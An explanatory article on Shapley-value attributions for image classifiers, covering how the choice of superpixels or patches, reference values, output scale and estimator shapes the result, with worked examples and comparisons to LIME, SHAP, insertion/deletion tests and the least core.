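# Shapley explanations of image classifiers: how image components and reference values change the result

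## How a prediction is divided among the parts of an image

A Shapley explanation of an image classifier assigns each region of an image a number that measures how much the region contributed to the classifier's score for one class, such as "dog". The method comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something together might share it. Here the regions are the players, and the score is what they share. To measure a region's contribution, an analyst hides it, alone and together with other regions, runs the classifier on each altered image and records how the score changes.

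Before calculating Shapley values, the analyst has to decide how to divide the image into regions and what to put in place of a hidden region. A region can't be left empty like a spreadsheet cell, because every pixel has a value. A grey square covering part of a lawn, for example, is still part of the picture.

### What a classifier takes in and returns

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an array of pixel values and returns one number for each class it was trained on. These numbers, called logits, can be any real number. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials, which makes the results positive and makes them add up to one. The probability of a class therefore depends on every logit. For example, the probability of "dog" falls if the logit for "wolf" rises, even if the logit for "dog"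 stays the same. Work on Shapley values often uses another scale, the log-odds log(p/(1−p)) of the class probability p, which Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024) describe as the typical choice in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*.

Most image classifiers are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each layer combines values from neighbouring positions, so later layers respond to larger areas. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which first cuts the image into a fixed grid of square patches. An image of H by W pixels gives HW/P² patches of P by P pixels, so a 224-pixel square image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a learned vector that marks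 the patch's position. The network also includes one extra token in the sequence, the class token. In the attention layers, every token can use information from every other token, however far apart their patches are, and the network computes the logits from the final state of the class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that a convolutional network has the two-dimensional neighbourhood built into each layer, whereas a transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data.

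This difference affects how part of an image can be hidden. A convolutional network computes over a full grid of pixels, so a hidden region must still hold some pixel values, and Sumiyasu and colleagues warn that these values may add a new feature as well as remove the old one. A transformer works on a sequence, so it also allows token removal, which leaves a patch out inside the network without changing any pixels.

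### Superpixels and patches

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. An explanation with an entry for each pixel would be too long to read, and no computer could try every combination, so analysts group pixels into components, which are regions they keep or remove as a whole. The simplest components are patches, the squares of a regular grid. For a vision transformer, these can match the squares that the network uses. But the grid doesn't follow the outlines of objects, so one patch may contain half an ear and some sky.

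A superpixel is a connected group of pixels of similar colour, so its shape follows the content of the image. A common way to find superpixels is SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), an algorithm presented in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods* (Achanta, Shaji and colleagues, 2011).

1. The user picks a number k of superpixels. The algorithm places k centres on a regular grid whose spacing g is the square root of the pixel count divided by k. With k = 50 on a 224-pixel square image, g is about 32 pixels.
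2. Each centre moves to the spot in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood where the colour changes least, so that it does not start on an edge or on a noisy pixel.
3. Each pixel joins the nearest centre among those whose search window, a square of side 2g, covers it. "Nearest" combines colour and position: D = √(d_c² + m²(d_s/g)²), where d_c is the distance in colour and d_s the distance in the image plane.
4. Each centre moves to the mean colour and position of its pixels, and step 3 runs again. Ten rounds suffice for most images.
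5. A final pass attaches stray pixels to a neighbouring superpixel, so that every superpixel is connected.

The constant m, which defaults to 10, sets the balance between colour and position. A large m gives compact, nearly square superpixels, while a small m gives irregular ones that closely follow the edges of objects. The components therefore depend on k and m as well as on the choice of SLIC. Quick shift, another algorithm, climbs towards dense clusters of similar pixels and, according to Achanta and colleagues, offers no direct control over the number or size of its superpixels.

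### The game

Let N be the set of all n components of an image x. A coalition S is any subset of N, including the empty one. For each coalition, the analyst builds an altered image x_S by keeping the pixels of the components in S and replacing all others with the reference value, such as mean grey, black, or a blurred copy of the original. The worth of the coalition, v(S), is the classifier's score on x_S for one chosen class. The same class is used for every coalition, even when another class scores higher on an altered image.

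The Shapley value of component i, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s for games among people, is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The second bracket is the change in score when i joins S. The first is the share of all n! possible orders of the components in which exactly the members of S come before i. In words: restore the components one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change that i brings.

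Four properties single this formula out.

- **Efficiency.** The values of all components add up to v(N) − v(none), the score of the intact image minus the score of the image with everything replaced. Textbook games set the worth of the empty coalition to zero, as do Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*. A classifier gives even a plain grey image some score for "dog", so here that score has to come off.
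- **Symmetry.** Two components that bring the same change to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same value.
- **Null player.** A component that never changes the score receives zero.
- **Additivity.** If one score is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. The values for the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "wolf" are therefore the differences between the values for each logit.

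Shapley's own list had only three axioms, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry on the Shapley value, because a stronger efficiency axiom covered the null player property. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) showed that the four properties determine a game's value even if they are required only for its subgames and the games formed by adding and subtracting those subgames. The argument for using the Shapley value on an image therefore does not depend on how credit should be divided in unrelated games.

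All four properties concern how v is divided and place no conditions on how v was constructed. A different segmentation or reference value produces a different game, and the formula divides that game just as correctly.

### An example with three components

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on grass, and the analyst divides it into head (H), body (B) and background (G). The score is the classifier's probability for "dog". These three components give 2³ = 8 coalitions. The numbers in this example are invented.

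| Components kept | none | H | B | G | H, B | H, G | B, G | H, B, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth v | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The components can be restored in six orders. In the order head (H), body (B), background (G), the score rises from 0.10 to 0.50, 0.80 and finally 0.90, so the head adds 0.40, the body 0.30 and the background 0.10. The same subtraction gives each component's contribution in the other five orders.

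| Order | Head | Body | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, B, G | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| H, G, B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B, H, G | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B, G, H | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| G, H, B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| G, B, H | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **0.50** | **0.25** | **0.05** |

The three averages add up to 0.80, which is 0.90 − 0.10, as efficiency requires.

Restoring the background alone has no effect (v(G) equals v(none)), but the background receives 0.05 because it helps once the head is visible. Game theorists call such an effect an interaction, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not account for. Alone, the head adds 0.40, the body 0.20 and the background nothing. The head and body together add 0.70, which is 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects. The head and background together add 0.50, also 0.10 more than their sum. The body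 and background together add exactly the sum of their separate effects, and there is no further interaction among all three components. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the components that take part in it, so the head gets 0.40 + 0.05 + 0.05, the body 0.20 + 0.05 and the background 0 + 0.05.

Only the Shapley values satisfy all four properties, because any game can be written as a sum of simpler games, each of which has a nonzero value only when every component in a particular group is present. In each simpler game, components outside the group are null players and get nothing, while those in the group are interchangeable and get equal shares. Efficiency fixes the total of these shares, and additivity means that a component's Shapley value is the sum of its shares across the simpler games.

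Calculating exact Shapley values for n components requires running the classifier on all 2ⁿ coalitions. Three components require only 8 runs, but the 196 patches of a standard vision transformer require about 10⁵⁹. Practical methods therefore sample coalitions or use known properties of the model.

### From LIME to SHAP

The practice of switching superpixels on and off came from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), not from Shapley values. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME as a way to explain any classifier from its inputs and outputs alone. LIME divides an image into superpixels, draws random coalitions of them, greys out the rest and records the classifier's probability for one class. It then fits a linear model to these records, and the model's coefficients, one per superpixel, are the explanation. *When Superpixels Fail on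 Documents* (2026) describes the same pipeline of segmentation, perturbation and a local surrogate model.

LIME uses the same components and reference values as a Shapley explanation but combines the results differently. Its linear fit weights each altered image by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the image's distance from the original and σ is a width set by the user, so images closer to the original count more. A selection step then picks K superpixels, and a least-squares fit gives them their coefficients. The remaining superpixels get a coefficient of zero, even if they affect the score. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 in their example with Google's Inception network.

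For the dog photograph, if σ is so small that only the intact image and the three images with one component missing count, the fit reproduces those four scores exactly. Its coefficients are 0.60 for the head, 0.30 for the body and 0.10 for the background, so the ranking stays the same in this case but the amounts change. The coefficients add up to 1.00, although the score rose by only 0.80 from the empty image to the full one, and the fitted line predicts an impossible probability of −0.10 for the empty image.

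Software defaults determine many of the remaining choices. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) names Quick-Shift rather than SLIC as LIME's standard segmentation. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the LIME implementation's defaults as 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. Fifty superpixels form about 10¹⁵ coalitions, so the fit uses only a tiny fraction of them.

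*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) observes that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a base value plus one number for each component present. Three of these methods already used Shapley values. One retrained the model on every subset of its input features, and the other two avoided retraining by sampling. The remaining methods were LIME and two techniques for neural networks. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The explanation must add up to the model's output, absent features must get zero, and a component's value must not fall if the model changes so that the component's contribution grows or stays the same in every coalition. LIME with its usual weights does not meet all three. With different weights and no limit on the number of components, LIME's regression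 returns Shapley values, and the estimator called Kernel SHAP is based on this result. The name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations, covers the whole family.

Lundberg and Lee's theorem takes as given a rule for translating "present" and "absent" into actual inputs. The rule they proposed defines the worth of a coalition S as the model's expected output over all inputs that agree with x on the components in S. For a photograph, that would mean averaging the output over the plausible ways to complete the hidden part. They then simplified this with two assumptions. If the features are independent of one another, the hidden part can come from any image, regardless of what remains visible. If the model is also linear, one average input can replace all of them. Filling the hidden part with a single grey corresponds to making both assumptions, but neither fits image classification well, since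 neighbouring regions of a photograph depend on each other and deep networks are far from linear.

Early descriptions of LIME differ on what replaces a missing superpixel. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the superpixel as "grayed out", while Lundberg and Lee say LIME replaces it with an average of neighbouring pixels. The two methods produce different images, which the classifier may well score differently.

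### Insertion and deletion scores

Researchers have no ground truth for what a network used to make a prediction, so they often judge an explanation by testing whether the components it ranks highest actually affect the score. The two most common tests come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which describes a method that ranks pixels by averaging over random masks. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* traces the idea behind these tests to a 2016 measure by Samek and colleagues.

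To compute the deletion score, the tester starts with the intact image, removes pixels from most to least important according to the attribution, and plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed. The score is the area under that curve, and lower is better because a good ranking should reduce the probability quickly. For the insertion score, the tester starts with every pixel hidden and restores pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better. With superpixels or patches, each pixel takes the attributed importance of its component.

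For the dog, suppose the three components have equal area and both tests use the same reference value. Removing the head, body and background in that order takes the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, and the area under the straight lines between those points is 0.30. Restoring them in the same order takes the probability from 0.10 to 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90, with an area of 0.60. The opposite ranking, background first, gives 0.60 for deletion and 0.30 for insertion. On ImageNet photographs and the convolutional network ResNet50, Petsiuk and colleagues reported a deletion score of 0.108 for their method and 0.122 for LIME, and an insertion score of 0.727 for their method and 0.694 for LIME.

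These tests also use reference values. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant but began insertion from a blurred copy of the image. They had noticed that a classifier could mistake an oval region restored on a plain canvas for a balloon, and that blur reduced this problem because it lacks sharp edges. They did not use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings. These reasons are sensible, but the choice of fill now affects both the explanation and its score.

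The Shapley value also isn't designed to optimize either score. Two components that carry the same information can both have high values, although restoring the second adds little once the first is there. Sumiyasu and colleagues developed a method that accounts for this overlap when choosing the next patch to restore. They tested it on fully masked images that a vision transformer had classified correctly before masking. The method reached 90% accuracy with 4% of the patches restored, against 25% when they restored patches by Shapley value. An ordinary Shapley explanation can therefore do poorly on insertion even if it divides the model's score exactly as defined.

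### What the analyst has to choose

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts methods of this kind by how they remove features, which model behaviour they analyse, and how they summarise each feature's effect. A companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), adds that the removal technique is interchangeable between methods, so a LIME explanation and a Shapley explanation can replace removed features in the same way, and two Shapley explanations can replace them differently. For images, it helps to split these three choices into five.

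An explanation can only assign credit to the components chosen for it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every sepia photograph "retro". It responds to a tint that covers the whole picture, which no list of superpixels can express. Some analysts arrange components in nested groups, for which there is a variant of the Shapley value called the Owen value.

The reference value determines what "absent" means, and with it every worth except that of the intact image.

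The output scale changes each part's share of the total. Converting the dog's eight probabilities to log-odds gives Shapley values of 2.55 for the head, 1.50 for the body and 0.34 for the background. The head's share drops from 62.5% to about 58%, and the background's rises from 6% to nearly 8%, even though the classifier and the altered images are the same.

A map shows the evidence for one chosen class, and the choice matters because one image can contain evidence for several. Petsiuk and colleagues found that ResNet50, given a photograph of two birds, also assigned a probability of 39% to "person", and that most of the evidence for "person" came from the bird on the left.

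The last choice is the estimator, the procedure that approximates the full sum over 2ⁿ coalitions. More computing time can bring a sound estimator closer to the exact Shapley values, but it cannot make up for a poor choice of components, reference value, scale or class, because those choices define the exact values.

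## What follows mathematically from the reference and the components

Some effects of the reference value and the components follow from the Shapley formula alone, so they hold for every classifier. The reference value determines how much score is divided among the components and which of them get exactly zero. The number of components can change how much credit a whole object or background receives.

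### Total, zeros and signs

Let f(x) be the classifier's score on the image x, and let r be the reference image, which has the reference value everywhere. The empty coalition corresponds to r, so by efficiency the Shapley values add up to f(x) − f(r). If a photograph scores 0.90 for "dog", a reference image that scores 0.10 leaves 0.80 to divide among the components, and one that scores 0.30 leaves 0.60. If the reference image scores higher than the photograph, the total is negative, so at least one component must have a negative value.

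If a component has the same pixels in x as in r, keeping it and hiding it produce the same image. It therefore never changes the score, and its value is exactly zero, however much the classifier relies on it. With a black reference, a uniformly black patch of a Labrador's coat gets zero even if the classifier needs that black to recognise the dog. With a blurred reference, a patch of clear sky surrounded by similar sky barely changes, so its value will usually be close to zero. A component can therefore get zero because the classifier ignores it or because it matches the reference, and the analyst needs a second reference to distinguish the two cases.

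Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) use this property in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. A rejected loan applicant may only want to know about things they can change, so the reference can have the same age as the applicant but a different education. Age then gets zero because it matches the reference. Similarly, if the reference for a photograph of a dog on a lawn is the same lawn without the dog, the lawn gets zero.

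The effect on signs is easiest to see in a linear model, where the score is a constant plus the sum of each component's brightness x times its weight w. Restoring a component from the reference brightness r changes its term from wr to wx, whatever else is visible, so its Shapley value is w(x − r). The table gives the Shapley values for two components, with black as 0 and white as 1.

| Reference | First component (w = 2, x = 0.4) | Second component (w = 1, x = 0.9) | Total |
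|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.7 |
| Grey (0.5) | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| White (1) | −1.2 | −0.1 | −1.3 |

All three rows are correct for the same model and image, but each compares the image with a different reference. The first component raises the model's score compared with black and lowers it compared with grey, because the score increases with brightness and the component is brighter than black but darker than grey. The second component has the larger effect with a black reference, but the first has by far the larger effect with a white one.

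The instruction "set the missing pixels to zero" is ambiguous for the same reason. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that an all-zero reference can give counterintuitive values because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. In an image file zero usually means black, but after the average training colour is subtracted, a common preprocessing step, zero means that average colour. Changing the units leaves the attributions unchanged if the reference is converted too, so that it still stands for the same colour. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property affine scale invariance.

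When components interact, the reference can also change how they share credit. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the function w(p − 2)(q − 3), which gives a score of w for inputs p = 3 and q = 4. If the reference values are 2 and 3, hiding either input makes the score zero, so each input gets 0.5w. If both reference values are 1, the score is 2w with both inputs hidden, −2w with only p present, −w with only q present, and w with both present. The Shapley values are then −w for p and 0 for q.

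Ren and colleagues call the second pair of reference values incorrect because it splits one interaction into four terms: a constant, an effect of each input and a joint effect. They prove that m incorrect values can turn a single such interaction into up to 2ᵐ terms, and they propose learning reference values that remove existing interactions without creating new ones. In their function, 2 and 3 are natural "off" values because each makes the product zero. A deep network has no such formula, and a component may have no "off" value. In that case, the method amounts to preferring the simplest explanation, which is reasonable but doesn't prove that one reference is right.

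### Three meanings of "missing"

Instead of choosing one reference image, the analyst can average over many. Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish three rules.

| Removal | What fills the hidden part | Total to divide | Value of a component the model does not use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One chosen reference image r | f(x) − f(r) | Zero |
| Marginal | The same part of images drawn at random from the data | f(x) − average score over the data | Zero |
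| Conditional | Likely completions, given the visible part | f(x) − average score over the data | Can differ from zero |

Marginal values are the average of the fixed values over all the reference images drawn. If the features are independent and the model is linear, as Lundberg and Lee assume, the marginal values equal both the conditional values and the fixed values for a mean image. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2022), Teneggi, Luster and Sulam fill hidden regions with the training mean and argue that independence holds approximately in the problems they study, such as finding sick cells in a blood smear.

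When random images supply the reference values, the analyst can fill all hidden components from one image or draw a separate image for each. Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference with a model that multiplies two binary inputs. In the data, the inputs are always equal, and they are both 0 as often as they are both 1. The model's score for the input (1, 1) is 1. If both values come from the same draw, the average score is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the inputs. If each value is drawn separately, the average is 0.25, which leaves 0.75.

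### The case for a fixed or marginal reference

Shapley's four properties are stated for the game v, but users care about the model f. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore restate the properties in terms of the model. For example, an input that the model does not use gets a value of zero, and an input's value for the sum of two models is the sum of its values for each model.

In this setting, the original four properties no longer single out one method. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from the reference to the input, also satisfies them. For the cube of the sum of two inputs, at inputs 5 and 1 with a reference of zero, the Shapley values are 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. Sundararajan and Najmi single out the Shapley value by adding affine scale invariance and a monotonicity condition, which requires that if the score never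 falls as an input grows, increasing that input does not reduce the value assigned to it.

This supports the Shapley value, but the theorem takes the reference as given. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that choosing a reference burdens the user and that sometimes no choice is compelling. For those cases they offer marginal removal, which still gives unused inputs zero attribution and does not make any single colour invisible.

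The main objection to both rules is that they create images unlike any in the training data, such as photographs with blacked-out regions or with pieces of other photographs pasted in. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues that a network's output on such inputs is uncontrolled and should not count as evidence about its normal behaviour.

A test of this used 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, and in the other 1%, the first five features had the opposite value. A model detected these outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation had to give those five features the highest values. Marginal removal failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest. It combined parts of different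 points, which created mismatched features that the model then classified as outliers. Conditional removal failed far less often. The test shows a real failure, but it is the least favourable case for marginal removal because the model's whole task was to detect unusual combinations.

Frye and colleagues add that two models can give the same outputs for all realistic inputs but get different marginal explanations. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on the entry for sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal value of sex fell to zero in the fine-tuned network, although other entries can reveal a person's sex. Conditional removal gave similar explanations for both networks.

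### The case for and against conditional removal

*Explaining by Removing* argues that conditional removal is the only rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability. The reason is clearest for a perfect classifier, whose score is the true probability of "dog" given the whole image. Averaging that score over likely completions of the visible part gives the true probability of "dog" given that part alone. Covering the hidden part with a grey square gives the classifier's score for an image containing a grey square, which need not match that probability.

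Frye and colleagues checked this interpretation on data from a drug-use survey, using a model that predicted from ten yes-or-no features whether a person had taken an eleventh drug. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated each feature's average contribution to accuracy. These contributions agreed with the original model's conditional values, so in this case the conditional values measured how much information each feature carried about the answer.

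A feature can carry information without the model using it. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) considers a model that adds two binary inputs that are always equal, and concludes that conditional removal could mislead. But marginal and conditional removal give the same Shapley values in that example, because the model treats the inputs alike. They differ if the model uses only the first input. For the input (1, 1), marginal removal then gives 0.5 to the first input and 0 to the second, while conditional removal gives 0.25 to each, because knowing either input reveals the other.

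The same happens if every training photograph of a train also shows rails. Conditional removal can give the rails credit even if the classifier uses only the train, so it is a poor way to test whether the classifier relies on the rails. Sundararajan and Najmi found this effect in a linear model that predicted the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of its ten inputs, but conditional removal gave nonzero values to the other seven.

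Defenders of conditional removal reply that it measures dependence on information rather than on particular inputs. This is fair, but it means that the method serves a different purpose from fixed and marginal removal. Conditional removal suits an auditor who suspects that a model has inferred a person's sex from other data. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier uses the background needs to change the background and keep the rest of the image, as fixed and marginal removal do.

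Conditional averages are also very hard to estimate in practice for photographs. The direct method is to find other data that match the visible part and average their scores. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if no other example matches even one feature, whichever feature is restored first brings the whole change in score and the later ones add nothing, so every feature gets the same value. Two photographs almost never share a component pixel for pixel, so this method would give a uniform map for nearly every image. Accepting near matches avoids that, but the values then depend on how near a match has to be.

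Frye and colleagues propose two ways to avoid the problem. The first is to train a generative model to fill in the hidden part of the image. The second is to train another network, using squared error, to predict the classifier's score on the whole image from the visible part. The best prediction under squared error is the conditional average, so this network estimates the worth of a coalition directly. On handwritten digits, both methods came closer to the required averages than pasting did, and the resulting maps showed the pen strokes more clearly. However, clear strokes do not prove that the classifier used them, and any error in the added model carries over into the explanation.

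### Merging and splitting components

The effect of the components follows from the equal split of interactions in the dog example. Let I(T) be the interaction of the components in a set T, or the separate effect if T contains only one component. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which Ren and colleagues use, the equal split holds in every game:

φ(i) = Σ I(T) / |T|, summed over all sets T that contain i.

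If the analyst merges components a and b into one, interactions that contain at most one of them keep the same number of members, so their shares stay the same. An interaction that contains both loses a member, so its shares may change.

| Members before merging | Share of a and b together, before | After merging | Share of each other member, before | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | I | I | none | none |
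| 3 | 2I/3 | I/2 | I/3 | I/2 |
| 5 | 2I/5 | I/4 | I/5 | I/4 |

If an interaction I has t members, including a and b, the two together get 2I/t before they are merged and I/(t − 1) afterwards. These amounts are equal only when t = 2. If no interaction involves three or more components, merging a and b therefore does not change their total or any other component's value. The dog photograph with head, body and background has only pair interactions, so the value of the merged head and body is the sum of their separate values.

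Higher-order interactions can move credit between objects and background. Suppose a score is 1 when the background and all k pieces of an object are visible, and 0 otherwise. The whole score is one interaction with k + 1 members, so the background gets 1/(k + 1). Its share is 0.5 if the object is one piece, 0.2 if it is four and 0.1 if it is nine. The object's share therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although the classifier gives the intact image the same score. The division is just as lopsided in the opposite case, where any single piece is enough for a score of 1.

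Large regions also get more total credit because they contain more superpixels. SLIC produces superpixels of roughly similar size, so a background that fills three quarters of the image might contain 30 of 40 superpixels. If the score is 1 when all 40 are present and 0 otherwise, the background gets 0.75, although the object is just as necessary. Owen values limit this effect by letting groups enter as blocks, but the analyst then has to choose the groups.

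The test for higher interactions has to use the finer division. When the object is one piece, the example above contains only a pair interaction, and the coarse game does not show that cutting the object into four would change the background's value.

### Replacing the Shapley value with the least core

*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, October 2026) proposes keeping the game but changing how its payoff is divided. The paper defines a contextual distractor as a region that raises the score when little else is visible but lowers it in the complete image. If D is such a region and C is the rest of the image, v(N) − v(C) is negative. The Shapley value averages D's contribution over all contexts, so D can still receive a positive value.

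They recommend the least core, another solution from game theory. It also divides the full total, but it minimizes the largest shortfall of any coalition, where the shortfall is the coalition's worth minus what its members receive. One coalition with a very high worth can therefore change the whole division.

Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, give an example with six components. Four useful components add 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two distractors add 5 each. A bonus of 60 applies when all four useful components are present without either distractor. The four useful components are therefore worth 100 together, the two distractors alone are worth 10, and all six are worth 50.

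Each distractor has a Shapley value of +3. It adds 5, and it destroys the bonus only if it enters after all four useful components and before the other distractor. This happens in one of every 30 orders, so the average loss is only 2.

In the least core, the values assigned to the useful four and the two distractors must add up to 50, although the two groups' separate worths add up to 110. Their shortfalls therefore add up to 60. The least core makes the larger shortfall as small as possible, so each is 30. This gives the useful four a value of 70 and the distractors −20.

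Merging components can produce this negative value without the least core. If the two distractors form one component, it enters last in one order out of five and then removes the bonus, so its Shapley value is 10 − 12 = −2. If the useful four also form one component, the distractors' Shapley value is −20, the same as in the least core. The positive Shapley values in the example depend on the division into six components as well as on averaging.

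Nagarajan and colleagues also prove a general result for a distractor treated as one component. They assume that its average effect never increases as more of the rest becomes visible. Let m be the number of other components, rⱼ the distractor's average effect when j of them are visible, and ε the largest shortfall in the least core. The distractor's Shapley value exceeds its least-core value by at least

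(1/(m + 1)) Σ (rⱼ − rₘ) − ε, summed over j from 0 to m − 1.

The theorem holds because the rest of the image, C, must receive at least v(C) − ε. The distractor can therefore receive at most rₘ + ε, while its Shapley value is the average of all the rⱼ. In the six-component example, with the distractors merged, the bound is 48 − 30 = 18, which equals the gap between −2 and −20. If ε is larger than the first term, the theorem does not guarantee a gap.

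In a controlled test, Nagarajan and colleagues trained classifiers on dogs, cats and birds, with a red marker on every dog image and 30% of the cat images. They kept cat images in which the marker helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones. On a vision transformer, marker patches averaged 0.419 under the Shapley value and −0.221 under the least core. On ResNet-50, both averages were positive, at 0.220 and 0.041.

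They then examined regions of ImageNet photographs that had passed a similar test for a change of sign. The Shapley value gave these regions more credit than the least core did in 82.5% of cases on ResNet-50 and 80.6% on a vision transformer, compared with 33.1% and 40.5% for randomly placed regions that did not change sign. This suggests that the gap between the Shapley value and the least core is related to the change of sign. However, because the researchers selected regions for that change, the results do not show how often distractors occur in ordinary photographs.

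The link between these experiments and the theorem is weaker than it looks, because the proof needs the constraint for C, the whole image except the distractor. That constraint was almost certainly missing in the marker test, where the researchers imposed constraints for the empty and full coalitions and only 6,400 random ones, out of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible with 64 patches. In artificial games with 10 and 14 components, Kera and colleagues found that sampling constraints made distractors harder to find. With a common rule for choosing among least-core solutions, the share of distractors with a negative value fell from 100% with all constraints to 87.7% with a tenth of them.

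That extra rule is needed because many divisions can have the same smallest shortfall. In the six-component example, one rule gives each distractor −10, while an ordinary solver returned +5 for one and −25 for the other. The distractors are interchangeable, so the solver's result violates symmetry. Any least-core rule that differs from the Shapley value violates at least one of Shapley's four properties.

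The least core also depends on the choice of reference. The ImageNet test removed a region by painting it the average ImageNet colour. In one photograph of a stove, restoring the fire while much of the surrounding image was visible lowered the stove logit from 9.00 to 7.80. With another fill, restoring the same fire might raise the logit. In the linear model above, the first component counts as a distractor with a grey reference but not with a black one. The least core and the Shapley value both give w(x − r) in that model, so switching from one to the other would not change the result.

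Kera and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet fully understand the practical advantages of the least core. An analyst who already suspects a particular region can use the definition of a distractor to test it with less computation. Running the classifier once with the region and once without it gives v(N) − v(C). Repeating the second run with other reference values shows whether the sign of this difference depends on the reference.

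## Exact and sampled calculations for convolutional and transformer classifiers

When an image is divided into about 16 components or fewer, a laptop can run the classifier on every coalition. The Shapley values then contain no sampling error, so anything odd in them comes from the components, the reference value, the score or the classifier. Researchers can also test sampling methods on games of this size by comparing the estimates with the exact values.

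### Two games small enough to compute completely

In *SVARM-IQ*, Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) evaluated every coalition for a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. The calculation had five steps.

1. Take a random ImageNet photograph and note the class to which the network gives the highest probability.
2. Divide the photograph into 14 superpixels with SLIC.
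3. For each of the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 coalitions, keep the pixels of the superpixels in the coalition and set all other pixels to grey. The earlier paper by Kolpaczki and colleagues, which introduced the sampling method SVARM and used the same game, calls this mean imputation, because the grey stands for an average value.
4. Run the network on each altered image and record the probability of the chosen class.
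5. Put the 16,384 probabilities into the Shapley formula.

The transformer, ViT-32-384, cuts each 384 × 384 pixel image into 144 patches of 32 × 32 pixels. These patches can form about 2 × 10⁴³ coalitions, far too many to evaluate, so the researchers grouped the patches.

1. Note the class with the highest probability, as before.
2. Group the 144 patches into 9 blocks of 16 patches each, or into 16 blocks of 9 patches each. The blocks are the components.
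3. For each of the 512 or 65,536 coalitions, replace the tokens of every patch in an absent block with an empty token. No pixels change colour.
4. Record the probability of the chosen class and apply the Shapley formula.

All the model runs for the tests, which also covered a language model, took about 10 hours on a laptop's graphics card.

### Two Labradors

The transformer correctly classified a photograph of two Labradors. When the image was divided into 16 blocks, every block had a positive value on its own. A reader of that map could conclude that blocks with similar values are equally important and that each one helps regardless of the others.

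Kolpaczki and colleagues also calculated the interaction of each of the 120 pairs of blocks. For blocks i and j and a coalition S that contains neither, the interaction is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over all such coalitions, with the same total weight for each size of S. In the earlier dog example, the head and the background have an interaction of 0.10 whether or not the body is visible, so their index is 0.10. The Labrador results use a version of the index in which the single values and the interactions together add up to the total.

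Some blocks with different parts of a face had strongly positive interactions. For example, the teeth and a pair of eyes added more together than separately. The three blocks that contained at least one whole eye had strongly negative interactions with each other, so once one was visible, another added much less than it would have alone. The map of single values does not show these interactions.

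Kolpaczki and colleagues interpret the negative interactions as redundancy, meaning that one block with eyes is enough. That is plausible, but the probability scale can also make the interaction negative when the blocks share no information. Suppose each of two blocks adds 2 to the log-odds, whatever else is visible. If the probability starts at 50%, one block raises it to 88% and both raise it to 98%, so the interaction is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. If it starts at 2%, one block raises it to 12% and both raise it to 50%, so the interaction is +0.28. Converting the 65,536 recorded probabilities to log-odds and repeating the calculation would show how much of the pattern comes from the scale, without new runs of the transformer.

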